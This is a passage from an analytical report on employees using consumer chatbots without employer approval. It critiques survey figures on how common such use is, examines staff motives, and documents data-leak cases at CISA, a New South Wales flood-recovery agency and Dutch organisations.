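Part of the gap between 49% and 66% arises because BlackFog's figure is a share of all its respondents, while PagerDuty's is a share of only those who had ever used AI for their work. In BlackFog's sample, 86% used AI for work at least weekly, so between 86% and 100% had ever done so, and the rate of unsanctioned use among those users was between 49% and 57%. The different bases therefore leave at least nine points of the gap unexplained.

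BlackFog's broader definition should have produced the higher rate. It counted tools that the employer had not sanctioned, including any that nobody had reviewed. PagerDuty counted only tools that people used "even though they believed they were not allowed", and still got the higher number. However, PagerDuty asked whether people had ever done this, so a single use in 2023 would count. It also polled staff at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue in the US, the UK, Japan and Australia, while BlackFog polled British and American staff at organisations with more than 500 employees. In PagerDuty's survey, the rate was higher at companies with 1,500 or more employees (72%) than at smaller ones (60%).

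Some of PagerDuty's other results give reason for caution. Of those who had used AI against company policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. That would mean nearly a third of everyone who had ever used AI for work had faced them, which is hard to believe when companies mostly cannot see such use. Some respondents may have said yes to whatever the questionnaire asked. PagerDuty also gives two figures for regular use of AI at work, 46% and 63%, without explaining the difference.

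Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. The share of respondents who had broken the rules was 63% in PagerDuty's UK report (2026) and 70% in its Australian report (2026). Each country had 250 respondents, and PagerDuty gives a margin of error of 6.2 points for a sample of that size, so the seven-point difference could easily be chance.

Headlines removed most of these qualifications. Udinmwen (2026), in *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, reported PagerDuty's result as two-thirds of office workers "secretly using banned AI tools". The article left out the base for that figure and the fact that 53% of the rule-breakers had received informal feedback or guidance about their use, which suggests it was not secret. A few days earlier, Hale (2026), in *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'*, had reported the same poll under a headline about "most of us". A reader of both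 stories might have taken them for two studies that agreed.

The table sets the main cross-sector surveys side by side, with the base of each figure.

| Survey | Respondents | Use AI for work | Use it without approval | Enter sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 32,352 employees, 47 countries | 58% at least every few months | 44% of AI users had broken a policy | 48% of AI users had uploaded company information to a public tool |
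| Thomson Reuters, in Butler, Mar–Apr 2026 | 1,816 professionals, 62 countries | 74% several times a week | 34% of all; 27% in government | – |
| BlackFog, Nov 2025 | 2,000 staff, UK and US | 86% weekly | 49% of all | 27% had shared data about employees (base unclear) |
| PagerDuty, Apr 2026 | 1,250 office staff, four countries | 46% or 63% "regularly" | 66% of those who had ever used AI for work | 34% had entered customer data in a public tool |

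The figures for sharing sensitive data are the least reliable. BlackFog says that 33% "of employees" have shared research or data sets on unsanctioned tools. That could mean 33% of all respondents, which would be two-thirds of those who use unsanctioned tools, or 33% of those users, which would be only 16% of all respondents. Butler reports that 43% of AI users had shared sensitive information without their employer's knowledge, but this comes from a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey that Butler cites only secondhand, through a law firm and a software maker.

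In PagerDuty's poll, 88% of office staff said they had put work-related information of any kind, including meeting notes, into a public AI tool, and 34% said they had put in customer data. Respondents in each of these polls decided for themselves what counted as confidential, and nobody checked the text. Data loss prevention software, which detects sensitive data leaving an organisation, could count actual transfers, but only from devices that the employer controls.

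BlackFog's survey also shows that the phrase "unapproved tool" leaves out much unsanctioned use. Of its respondents, 34% used free versions of tools that their company had approved, and 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. An employee could do either and still truthfully say that the tool was approved. Counting everyone who had used an approved tool in an unapproved way would raise BlackFog's total above 49%.

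### Doctors

Researchers have studied doctors more carefully, and their work shows that using AI can be very different from using a consumer chatbot. In *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) asked two samples of UK general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors, whether they had ever purposely used generative AI to assist in any aspect of clinical practice. In February 2024, 20% of 1,006 GPs said yes, and in January 2025, 25% of 1,005 did.

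In the later survey, 176 of the 249 users had used ChatGPT, or about 18% of all the GPs who answered. Others used specialised products such as Heidi Health, which writes up consultations. The questions covered tools and tasks, but not whether doctors had typed in anything that could identify a patient.

Doctors.net.uk, an online network for doctors, recruited the GPs from its members, gave each respondent a £7.50 voucher and closed the survey once about a thousand had answered. *General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK* (Kharko, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), which reports other answers from the same January 2025 survey, explains that a conventional response rate cannot be calculated for this method. About 25,500 GPs were active on the site at the time. Women made up 48% of the sample but 58% of registered GPs. The rise from 20% to 25% is larger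 than chance would normally produce between two random samples of this size, so use probably grew, but GPs who answer web surveys may not have been typical in either year.

Only 3% of the GPs said their employer had prohibited generative AI, and 11% said their employer had encouraged it. Kharko and colleagues conclude that much of the use is informal and without oversight. Most of these practices had neither approved nor forbidden the tools, and many GPs hardly had an employer to ask, since 44% of the respondents were partners or principals, who part-own the practice. The 35 GPs whose employer had banned the tools reported higher use than the rest, but the group is small, and employers may well have imposed the bans after discovering that doctors were using ChatGPT.

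A smaller American study came closer to a full count. In August 2025, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, emailed a questionnaire to all 70 hospitalists (clinicians who look after inpatients) at one large teaching hospital. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool. Of the 54 who answered, 36 (67%) used AI in clinical work. The share among all 70 was therefore between 51%, if none of the 16 others used AI, and 74%, if all of them did.

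Only six of the 36 named a consumer chatbot. Four chose ChatGPT, one Microsoft Copilot and one Google Gemini. Twenty-eight chose OpenEvidence, a service for American clinicians that draws its answers from medical journals and is free to verified users. Two-thirds of the hospitalists used AI without the hospital's endorsement, but only 11% named a general-purpose chatbot. The share who used one is probably higher, because the form allowed only one answer, and a doctor who relied on OpenEvidence but sometimes used ChatGPT would be counted only under OpenEvidence. Respondents also had to log in, which might have made doctors with something to hide hesitate, although the researchers collected no names.

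The result comes from one department in one hospital, with very few ChatGPT users, but it is still a reason for caution about the larger surveys. According to Bagla and colleagues, the American Medical Association found that 66% of 1,183 physicians used AI in 2024, almost exactly the rate at this hospital. They mostly used it to help with documentation, and some will have used tools that their hospital had bought.

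### Nurses, bank staff and soldiers

None of the surveys described so far gives a separate rate of unsanctioned use for nurses, bank staff or soldiers. Blease and colleagues summarise the nearest figure for nurses, which comes from a survey of 938 British public-sector workers in November 2023, when ChatGPT was only a year old. About a quarter of them worked in the National Health Service and 15% in the emergency services, with others in education and social work. Of the whole group, 22% used generative AI, and 45% knew of colleagues who did. The 45% figure doesn't show how many people use it, because a whole ward can know about the same nurse.

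Gillespie and colleagues compared industries only on AI use in general, so a bank clerk who used nothing but the bank's approved assistant would count as a user. At least 72% of employees in finance and insurance used AI at work every few months or more often. In health and social care the figure was no higher than 47%. The lowest figure, 43%, was for a category that combines government, public administration, defence and safety, so it probably reflects use by civil servants more than by soldiers. The researchers did not recruit a representative sample within each industry, and they treat these figures as rough.

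Gillespie and colleagues found that, among people who use AI equally often, careless or inappropriate use was no more common in one industry than in another. If that also holds for unsanctioned use, a larger share of staff should be breaking the rules in banks than in ministries or hospitals, because more bank staff use AI. But the researchers did not test this directly, and banks may also approve more tools, which would lower that share.

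### How a block can empty the logs

A network block stops work devices or the work network from reaching a listed website. Employers check whether a block has worked by looking at their logs, but the logs can be very misleading. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 300 employees of an agency use a consumer chatbot for work. The logs record the 200 who use it on work computers, but not the 100 who use it only on their own phones. The agency then blocks the chatbot. Of the 200, 20 continue on work computers because the block is incomplete, 120 switch to their phones, and 60 stop. The other 100 continue using it on their phones.

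| | Before the block | After the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On work computers, visible in logs | 200 | 20 | −90% |
| On private phones, invisible | 100 | 220 | +120% |
| All users | 300 | 240 | −20% |

The agency's logs show a 90% fall in use, but true use has fallen by 20%. The difference is displacement, meaning that the block has moved most of the use to places the agency cannot see. The agency could observe two in three users before the block and can now observe one in twelve. Its monitoring software does not cover the others.

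The agency can tell from its logs only that 180 people have disappeared from them. Total use would have fallen by 60% if all of them had stopped using chatbots, but not at all if all of them had switched to their phones. The agency would have to ask its staff to find out how many did each.

Surveys can also exaggerate the effect of a block, because a block tells staff that the practice is forbidden and may make them less willing to admit to it. Suppose that 80% of the 300 users would have admitted it before the block, but only 60% of the remaining 240 would afterwards. Surveys would then count 240 users before and 144 after, a fall of 40%, when the real fall was 20%. The logs would exaggerate the fall even more.

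Small samples also make the change harder to measure. If the agency has 1,000 staff, the true share of users has fallen from 30% to 24%. With 200 randomly chosen people answering each time, sampling error on the change would be about eight points either way, so the real fall of six points could show up as no change or as a fall of twelve. Surveying all staff with the same anonymous questions before and after the block would remove the sampling error if everyone replied, but it would not make people more willing to admit what they do on their phones.

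## Why staff use consumer chatbots without approval

Employers need to find out why staff use ChatGPT without approval, because each likely reason calls for a different remedy. Staff may have no approved tool, or one that works less well than the free alternative. They may not know what the rules allow, or they may knowingly break them because they think the time saved is worth the risk.

| Explanation | Remedy it predicts | What would count against it |
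|---|---|---|
| No approved tool exists | Supply one | Staff who get an approved tool keep using others as much as before |
| The approved tool is worse | Improve it, or buy the one staff prefer | Staff use a private account for the same product their employer has bought |
| The rules are unclear | Write short rules and make sure staff see them | Staff who can state the rule break it as often as staff who can't |
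| Staff know the rule and think the gain is worth it | Make detection likelier, or cut the work that makes the gain attractive | Staff stop as soon as someone tells them the rule |

One person can have several of these reasons. Researchers have rarely asked the same people about all four, so most of the evidence covers only one or two.

### Staff with no approved tool

Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in March 2025. In seven EU countries, 65% of respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI of any kind. At least 46% of these respondents had therefore used generative AI at work without knowing of any AI adopted by their employer.

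The same subtraction gives at least 38% in the United States and 19% in the United Kingdom. In South Africa it gives about a third, although just over half of the respondents there said their employer had adopted AI. The gap does not shrink steadily as more employers adopt AI, as it should if a missing tool were the whole explanation. However, the samples are not closely comparable. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and half of the South African respondents were under 30. They also did not ask whose account people used, so their view that many were on consumer terms is an inference, though a reasonable one.

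Interviews for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British councils and in services for children with special educational needs, suggest that delays in providing official tools push staff towards public ones. One interviewee described practitioners pasting sensitive data about children into general-purpose chatbots. Several interviewees were consultants and policy advisers, who were describing other people's motives.

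### What Swedish doctors did with ChatGPT

The most detailed account of staff's reasons comes from a Swedish survey by Petersson and colleagues. A polling company invited 557 eligible doctors from its panel of health professionals, and 357 of them (about 64%) completed the questionnaire between December 2023 and January 2024. Each received about $148. Only doctors who already used AI at work could take part, so the survey covers their reasons for using it but not how common its use is. Some of the 357 may not have used unapproved tools, because the researchers' definition of AI included image-recognition and triage systems that a hospital might have bought.

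The researchers had not planned to study unapproved use. They asked doctors four open questions: how AI had changed their work, what would make it easier, what had influenced their decision to use AI, and what stood in the way of adopting it. While sorting the answers, they noticed doctors describing tools that nobody had procured or certified, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices. They then restarted the coding and grouped this use into four purposes.

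Doctors asked ChatGPT for second opinions on clinical work, as they would a colleague. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and received a list of possible diagnoses. Others used it for rare conditions or symptoms that were hard to interpret, and one found that it worked better in English than in Swedish. Administrative use was mostly explaining things to patients. One doctor had it turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could follow. Doctors also used it to keep up with research in their field. Some were just curious, and several had programmed their own tools to see what the technology could do.

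Petersson and colleagues conclude that doctors were mainly making up for the lack of approved, accessible AI in their hospitals. That explanation fits the patient letters and the rare cases, since ChatGPT was barely a year old and few hospitals probably had an approved equivalent. It fits curiosity less well, because a doctor who wants to experiment may do so whatever the hospital supplies. The researchers did not count the answers under each purpose, so curiosity might explain very little of the use or a good deal of it. None of the doctors who asked for better administrative tools said whether they wanted the hospital to approve them.

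In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, a commentary on the study, Rader and Brownstein (2026) accept that hospitals have been too slow. They recall that doctors sent photographs of wounds through ordinary messaging apps before secure systems existed. But they argue that approving tools faster will not be enough unless hospitals also earn trust. Their main example is a data platform that the English health service bought from the American company Palantir. About 60,000 patients withdrew their records from it over roughly four months in 2026. These withdrawals are a good reason to consult patients, but they do not show that doctors would give up ChatGPT if their hospital were more trusted.

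### Staff whose approved tool is worse

A psychologist interviewed for *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (Johnson, Yang and colleagues, 2026) said their workplace had banned ChatGPT and supplied Microsoft Copilot instead, "which is very inferior". The study is based on interviews with only 12 clinicians, and the psychologist did not say whether anyone had gone back to ChatGPT as a result.

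Staff preferences are clearer when nobody steers them. At the American hospital that Bagla and colleagues surveyed, which neither endorsed nor blocked any AI tool, most AI users relied on a specialised medical service and few on ChatGPT. Those doctors seem to have wanted a tool suited to the task, which a general chatbot usually was not. A hospital that accepted this explanation would look at which tools its staff had chosen before buying any.

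Quality cannot be the only reason, though. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, the 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. In BlackFog's survey, a third of staff used the free version of a tool that their company had approved. The paid version is normally at least as good, so these people probably had other reasons. Perhaps the company had bought too few licences, or they were used to an account that held their old chats. Giving everyone a licence might get them to switch, but improving the product would not.

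### Staff who don't know the rules

Johnson and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 278 Australian clinicians, which ran until April 2026. Of these, 24% said their workplace's rules on using AI for administrative tasks were unclear, and 16% said the same of the rules on using it during sessions with clients. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, more than half of all respondents, and 65% of those in the UK, said there was not enough guidance.

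The British government published guidance, its Generative AI Framework, in January 2024, but 14 months later only 8% of the British respondents said they knew of it. Even that figure may be too high, because 9% of the Americans also said they knew of it, though they had no reason to read a British framework. Some respondents probably ticked the box without knowing of it. Staff can also fail to find their own employer's rules. A council employee interviewed for *Fault Lines* called the local policy "long winded full of IT jargon" and said it was "buried somewhere".

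The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave a similar account of the US military before it opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025. "It wasn't really clear where to go for it," he said, and the rules on what staff could do were also unclear, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. He added that staff already used AI in their private lives and that it "just wasn't available at work". The claim about availability is not quite right, since the Air Force and Army already had chatbots, but the Army's ban on the Air Force's chatbot could easily have left soldiers unsure what was allowed. Michael was also promoting his own platform. Because the Pentagon introduced a tool and new rules at the same time, its experience cannot show which of them staff had lacked.

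Clearer rules may not reduce use. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) draws on an early 2024 survey of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Those whose employer had a policy on generative AI used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, and some of them may have read the policy as permission. They also knew more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, although knowledge was low overall. Where there was no policy, people relied on their own judgement, and those who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less. The researchers found no sign that restrictions and awareness measures differed in their effect. However, they surveyed only users, so they would have missed anyone whom a policy had persuaded to stop. Employers may also have written policies because their staff already used ChatGPT widely.

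The Australian survey is also inconclusive. Clinicians who named a banned or unclear policy as a concern had 39% lower odds of using AI with clients every day, but the margin of error runs from 66% lower to 7% higher. The survey also combined bans and unclear rules in one item, although they call for different remedies.

### Staff who know the rule and break it

Some people say they know they lack approval, including two-thirds of the AI users in PagerDuty's poll. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) gives more detailed accounts from outside the four sectors, based on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight of them worked for companies that did not allow generative AI, and some of those eight admitted to using it in secret. One explained that finding a chat message during a meeting meant pressing a string of keys while colleagues waited.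 For these employees the chatbot does more than save time, so a penalty that deters a sighted colleague might not deter them. An employer could remove much of the motive by making its meeting software easier to use.

Staff in hospitals and clinics mention saving time more than any other benefit. Of the Australian clinicians, 78% said they used AI because it saves time and improves productivity. One interviewee said that writing case notes used up the half hour that clinicians need to recover between clients. The retired Army officer Crispin Burke writes in an opinion piece, Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), that overloaded military leaders put off evaluations, awards and counselling first, and that many now draft them with chatbots.

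Saving time explains rule-breaking only where staff have no approved chatbot, or where the approved one is slower or harder to use. Higher expectations may also use up the time saved. About 80% of the generative AI users surveyed by Esnaashari and colleagues said it made them more productive, and nearly a third said it had raised what was expected of them. In South Africa, where people used it most, more than half said expectations had risen. Staff who face higher expectations would find it hard to give the tool up, even if they learned that it was against the rules.

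Petersson and colleagues suggest why professionals in particular might accept the risk. Doctors are used to deciding for themselves what is best for a patient, and they see the benefit of a quick second opinion at once, whereas legal and security problems fall mostly on the hospital and may come much later. The Australian figures are consistent with this. Clinicians who preferred human judgement, or who doubted that they could judge a chatbot's answers, had about a quarter the odds of using AI with clients every day. Clinicians' use of AI was much more closely linked to these professional doubts than to worries about workplace policy. Still, the researchers asked about doubts and use at the same time, and people who rarely use AI may have had less chance to become confident with it.

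Knowingly defying an outright ban cannot be the usual reason British council staff use chatbots without approval. Only 3% of councils that answered a 2025 consultation by the Local Government Association, which represents them, had completely banned generative AI on council devices, according to *Fault Lines*. Staff mostly face limits on its use instead, which they may not know about.

### What hiding it reveals

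Some employees hide their chatbot use for reasons other than a rule against it. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that in the 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Some of them must have had their employer's permission. Burke cites research by Anthropic in which some employees said they hid their use because they feared AI would replace them, and others because they finished routine tasks early and idled the rest of the time. Relaxing the rules would not change either motive.

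People also hide their use when no clear rule forbids it. An Australian counsellor said that the workplace did not clearly encourage AI, but that "lots of people" used it privately. The software professionals who worked under a ban hid their use more deliberately, taking care not to leave behind AI-written material that could get them into trouble. Both groups would tell a pollster that they conceal their use, though only the software professionals were breaking a rule.

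### Unapproved messaging apps at the Pentagon

Staff were doing official business on messaging apps their employers did not control long before ChatGPT, and investigators have studied the causes more closely than anyone has studied the causes of unapproved chatbot use. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2 December 2025) reviews seven earlier reports by the Pentagon's own inspectors. All four explanations appear in the cases those reports describe.

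When the pandemic sent staff home in 2020, parts of the department were not ready, and people turned to unauthorised video apps and their own laptops and phones. US Air Force personnel in Romania who handled supplies for Ukraine sent official information from personal devices. The Air Force had given them neither the right equipment nor guidance on what was classified. Other staff could not use their official tools to talk to foreign partners, and the department's chief information officer conceded in 2025 that this was still partly true.

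The rules on exceptions were also confusing. The main instruction let the heads of the department's components approve an outside app but gave no procedure for doing so. A 2023 memorandum reserved the final decision for the chief information officer's security chief, but the instruction's 2025 revision left that out. The chief information officer agreed that people were confused. But some staff chose an app because it looked secure, which the policy expressly rules out as a reason. The director of the Defense Digital Service used an unauthorised app and condoned its use by his staff. Four of his 11 subordinates described a perception that people used it to avoid freedom-of-information and record-keeping rules.

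People often pick a messaging app because the person they need to reach is already on it, a reason that does not apply to chatbots. But missing equipment, convenience and a tolerant boss could lead staff to use either one without approval.

Pentagon officials disagreed about why staff put unreleased information on outside apps. The intelligence and security office blamed poor compliance rather than lack of awareness, citing a survey in which 96% of the components that replied said their staff knew about the risks and had training on them. The survey is weak evidence, because one representative answered for each component. Separately, the chief information officer thought it redundant to add the subject to the annual cyber training. The inspectors replied that current training was insufficient because staff had not consistently complied with the policy. That doesn't follow, since people can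 break a rule they understand. The inspectors also asked the intelligence and security office to assess how many people across the department used such apps. The office refused, citing privacy and doubts about accuracy, and offered to add two questions to a survey planned for 2027. The questions would ask leaders whether they know if their staff use the apps, with an instruction not to ask the staff.

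### Whether senior people break the rules more

Senior staff seem to use chatbots more. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 77% of supervisors had used generative AI, against 62% of other staff. But supervisors were also more aware of the guidelines, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone had broken them. Among clinicians at the American hospital, years in practice made no clear difference. Of those with up to six years, 69% used AI, against 61% of those with more, a gap that could easily be chance in a group of 54.

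According to Burke, Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, told a convention that "Chat and I are really close lately." Taylor used a chatbot to predict supply shortages and make personal decisions, and encouraged his subordinates to do the same. Burke does not say which product or account it was, so it is unclear whether Taylor broke a rule. Burke theorizes that executives may use chatbots more because they are short of time or trust the answers more.

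Some senior officials do break the rules. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used Signal, a commercial messaging app, on his personal phone to send nonpublic information about military strikes roughly two to four hours before they took place. *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth's Signal Use* (McBrien, 2025) quotes the inspectors' finding that he "did not comply" with the department's policy. Cases like this cannot show how common rule-breaking is among senior officials, because a senator is much more likely to demand an inquiry into a cabinet secretary's phone than into a clerk's. A 2022 Pentagon-commissioned study of unauthorised disclosures did find that some managers believed they "outrank" the need for training.

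A boss's behaviour may matter most for what other staff learn from it. One of the software professionals, who sometimes manages other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to forbidden AI use a few times and expected to keep doing so as long as the work was good. The Pentagon's inspectors asked for special training, with a test, for political appointees, generals, admirals and senior civilian executives. The chief information officer partly agreed and proposed one-to-one sessions run by the security office that supports each official.

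## How confidential information has leaked

An employee who enters confidential text into a consumer chatbot without permission has leaked it, even if nobody outside the chatbot company ever reads it. In the best-documented leaks, nobody has publicly shown that an outsider read the text. Four of these leaks are compared below.

| Who | What they entered | How it came to light | When the public learned | Known outside readers |
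|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting head of CISA, summer 2025 | Contracting files marked "for official use only" | Automated alerts | January 2026, from the press | None reported |
| Contractor at an Australian state agency, March 2025 | Spreadsheet with details of 2,031 people | Internal IT monitoring | October 2025, from the agency | None found |
| Staff of the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven, 2025 | Personal data of residents and colleagues | – | By early February 2026 | Unclear |
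| Employee of a Dutch family doctor's practice, by August 2024 | Patients' medical data | Report to the regulator | August 2024, without the practice's name | None reported |

### The acting head of CISA

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the US government's civilian networks against hackers. Madhu Gottumukkala became its acting director in May 2025 and soon asked for permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for most employees. The department already had an approved chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps what staff type inside federal networks. That summer, he uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, according to a Politico report relayed by TechRepublic. None of the documents was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", which restricts public release.

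The department's sensors detected the uploads. One official said the sensors raised several alerts in the first week of August alone. Senior officials then began reviewing whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken policy. The department's acting general counsel and its chief information officer took part, and Gottumukkala met senior officials to go over what he had uploaded.

Department policy calls for an investigation after such an exposure and a decision on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. When Politico published its story on 27 January 2026, nearly six months after the alerts, the outcome of the review was still unclear.

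CISA disputes the dates. Its spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception granted to some employees. The officials who spoke to Politico said the alerts came in August. Both could be right if the sensors, or the people reading their output, flagged the July uploads a few weeks late. Otherwise, either the officials have the month wrong or he kept using ChatGPT after mid-July. If the exception had ended by then, the later uploads would have been clearly unsanctioned.

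The exception let him open a website that the department normally blocks, but it does not establish whether he was allowed to upload those files. McCarthy said he had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place". In the statements that TechRepublic quotes, she does not say what the controls were or mention the documents. The alerts may have been one of the controls, but they notified the department of the uploads without preventing them.

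CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under an exception, in a statement reported by Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). The account of the documents, the alerts and the review comes from four officials whom Politico did not name. They worked in a department with open quarrels about him. At least six career employees had gone on leave after a dispute over a polygraph test he took, and he had tried to remove CISA's chief information officer. One of the officials said Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT "and then he abused it". Any grievance they had would not make their account false, and it would be odd for four officials to invent a departmental review, but outsiders cannot check the details.

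Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, tried to get them on the record. In a letter to Gottumukkala on 5 February, Grassley (2026) asked eight questions:

- whether each allegation in the Politico story was accurate
- why Gottumukkala had sought permission to use ChatGPT, and on what basis the agency had given it
- what the "short-term and limited" scope of his use had been, and what the actual scope was
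- what guidance he had received
- which documents he had uploaded, with copies
- what the review had found, in an unredacted version
- whether anyone had tried to contact OpenAI about removing the documents, and if not, why not
- whether he had gone on using the public version for government business, or planned to

Grassley also asked for the records behind several of the answers, which could settle the dispute about dates. The question about removal matters because deleting the files promptly in August would have reduced the exposure, though it would not have undone any training on them.

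Grassley wanted the answers by 19 February. A chairman's letter is a request, and an official can ignore it more easily than a subpoena.

### A spreadsheet of flood victims

The Australian leak is much better documented than the one at CISA because the Australian agency published its own account and a parliamentary committee questioned the people in charge. The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority runs the Resilient Homes Program, which offers buybacks, retrofits and relocations to homeowners hit by floods in the north of the state. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the authority uploaded an Excel file from the program to ChatGPT. The file had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

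The worker had downloaded the file from the program's customer database and put it into a personal ChatGPT account. Kristie Clarke, an executive director at the authority, told the hearing that this broke the state government's IT policies (Butcher, 2026, *New details emerge on RA data breach*). Officials call the worker a contractor in some statements and a temporary employee in others. It is unclear from the accounts what the worker wanted ChatGPT to do with the spreadsheet.

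The file contained the names, addresses, dates of birth and contact details of 2,031 people, along with some health information and brief comments on their finances. It did not contain bank details, or the driving licence, passport, Medicare and tax file numbers that criminals commonly use to impersonate people. This lowers the risk of impersonation, but not the harm to an applicant who told the state about an illness to get a house repaired and would not want a stranger to know.

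The authority's IT monitoring detected the file, but the authority took months to work out what was in it. If the worker had used a business account, an administrator could probably have opened the chat. Instead, the authority had to ask the worker for the file. "Unfortunately, the contractor did not provide the correct files in the first instance," Clarke said, and the authority had to ask several times. It also hired forensic specialists, who sorted through more than 10,000 records to find out which people could be identified from them.

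Janelle Saffin, the minister responsible, told the hearing that she formally learned of the breach on 7 July, 114 days after the last possible date of the upload. The public waited another 91 days, until Saffin's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025) announced the breach and an expert review on 6 October. She later said the delay "wasn't satisfactory". The forensic work explains part of it, but an earlier warning to every applicant would not have required the final list of 2,031 names. Such a warning might also have alarmed thousands of people whose data had never left the authority.

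New South Wales law requires agencies to notify people as soon as practicable when a breach is likely to cause them serious harm, according to the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025). The privacy commissioner, Sonia Minutillo, said on 10 October that personal information "must never be entered into public platforms", and that agencies are responsible for making contractors follow the rules too.

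### Whether anyone else saw the flood data

The NSW Reconstruction Authority's descriptions of the risk are hard to reconcile. It first said there was no evidence that anyone had made the information public, but that it could not rule this out. Later it told applicants there was no evidence that a third party had seen the data, and that it believed the risk of misuse was low. Yet in March 2026 it entered the leak in its public register of eligible breaches, which it describes as covering breaches likely to cause serious harm. The entry lists the time for which the information was available as "Ongoing".

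These statements can be reconciled if the legal category reflects how damaging the data would be in the wrong hands and the reassurance reflects how likely the authority thinks that is. "Ongoing" probably means that the authority cannot show that every copy is gone, which is reasonable to record when the text is in somebody else's account. It doesn't establish that the spreadsheet is open to the public.

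The evidence that nobody saw the file is also limited. The state's cybersecurity agency has been searching for it on the internet and the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. That search could find a copy that was published or openly offered for sale, but it would not find a contractor who read part of the file while reviewing chats for OpenAI, or a thief who took the worker's password and kept what was in the account. The authority's belief that the risk is low is still plausible, because most stored chats probably never reach anyone who would misuse them.

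The independent review called for stronger policies, clearer decision-making and more regular checks of data security. The worker no longer works for the authority. The authority has since limited manual downloads from some of its main systems, added controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools, improved staff training and begun to set up a dedicated privacy function. Limiting downloads could also prevent other leaks, since someone who cannot download 12,000 rows from a database cannot email them or lose them on a memory stick.

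### The Dutch cases

The municipality of Eindhoven reported a data leak after staff put personal data into public AI tools, and its news archive lists the notice. Staff uploaded data about residents and colleagues out of ignorance and convenience, not malice, according to Westhoeve (2026) in *AI in the Workplace*, an article for the Dutch law firm Ploum. Westhoeve describes the scope and impact of the leak as unclear.

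That may be because of the number of people involved. The Australian authority was dealing with one worker and one spreadsheet, and still needed months to establish whose data it contained. Eindhoven would have had to do the same for several employees, possibly on several tools, and each may have remembered only some of what they had entered.

Eindhoven reported the leak ten days after the Dutch data protection authority ended its intensified supervision of the municipality. The authority had imposed the supervision because of weaknesses in how Eindhoven handled privacy, including too little knowledge among its departments. In its letter of 13 October 2025 ending the supervision, the authority wrote that Eindhoven had met all the conditions, as the Dutch news site PONT Data&Privacy reports.

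The improvements that satisfied the regulator included a new privacy policy, but staff can keep pasting text into free websites even under a good policy. Some of the uploads may also have happened before the improvements took effect. Eindhoven may have found the leak because it had become better at looking, and a municipality that never checked would not have found one.

The same regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had warned about this kind of leak more than a year earlier. In *Caution* (2024), it said it had recently received several reports of breaches in which employees had shared personal data with a chatbot. An employee of a family doctor's practice had entered patients' medical data. At a telecoms company, an employee had entered a file that included customers' addresses, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

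The medical case may have involved another company's product built on OpenAI's model rather than the ordinary ChatGPT website. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) describes the tool as a "ChatGPT-based programme". If it was another company's product, the practice would have had to find out what data both companies kept. Either way, the data went to the servers of a company that might use it for training. The regulator called sharing medical data with a technology company in this way a serious violation of patients' privacy.

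The regulator defines a data leak as access to personal data that is not allowed or not intended. Both Dutch cases therefore counted as leaks because the chatbot company had access, whether or not anyone else read the data. This definition makes more events reportable, and a reported leak is little indication of whether a patient was harmed. According to Computable, the regulator found that staff often used chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules.

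### What official counts leave out

European law requires organisations to report a personal data breach to their regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Dutch organisations reported 39,407 breaches in 2025, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026). That total is no help in estimating how much confidential text reaches chatbots, because the regulator has no category for it:

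| Type of breach, Netherlands, 2025 | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 25,189 | 64% |
| Email | 4,245 | 11% |
| Other | 4,074 | 10% |
| Cyberattack | 2,428 | 6% |
| Data given to the wrong customer or put in the wrong file | 2,020 | 5% |
| Data published by accident | 688 | 2% |
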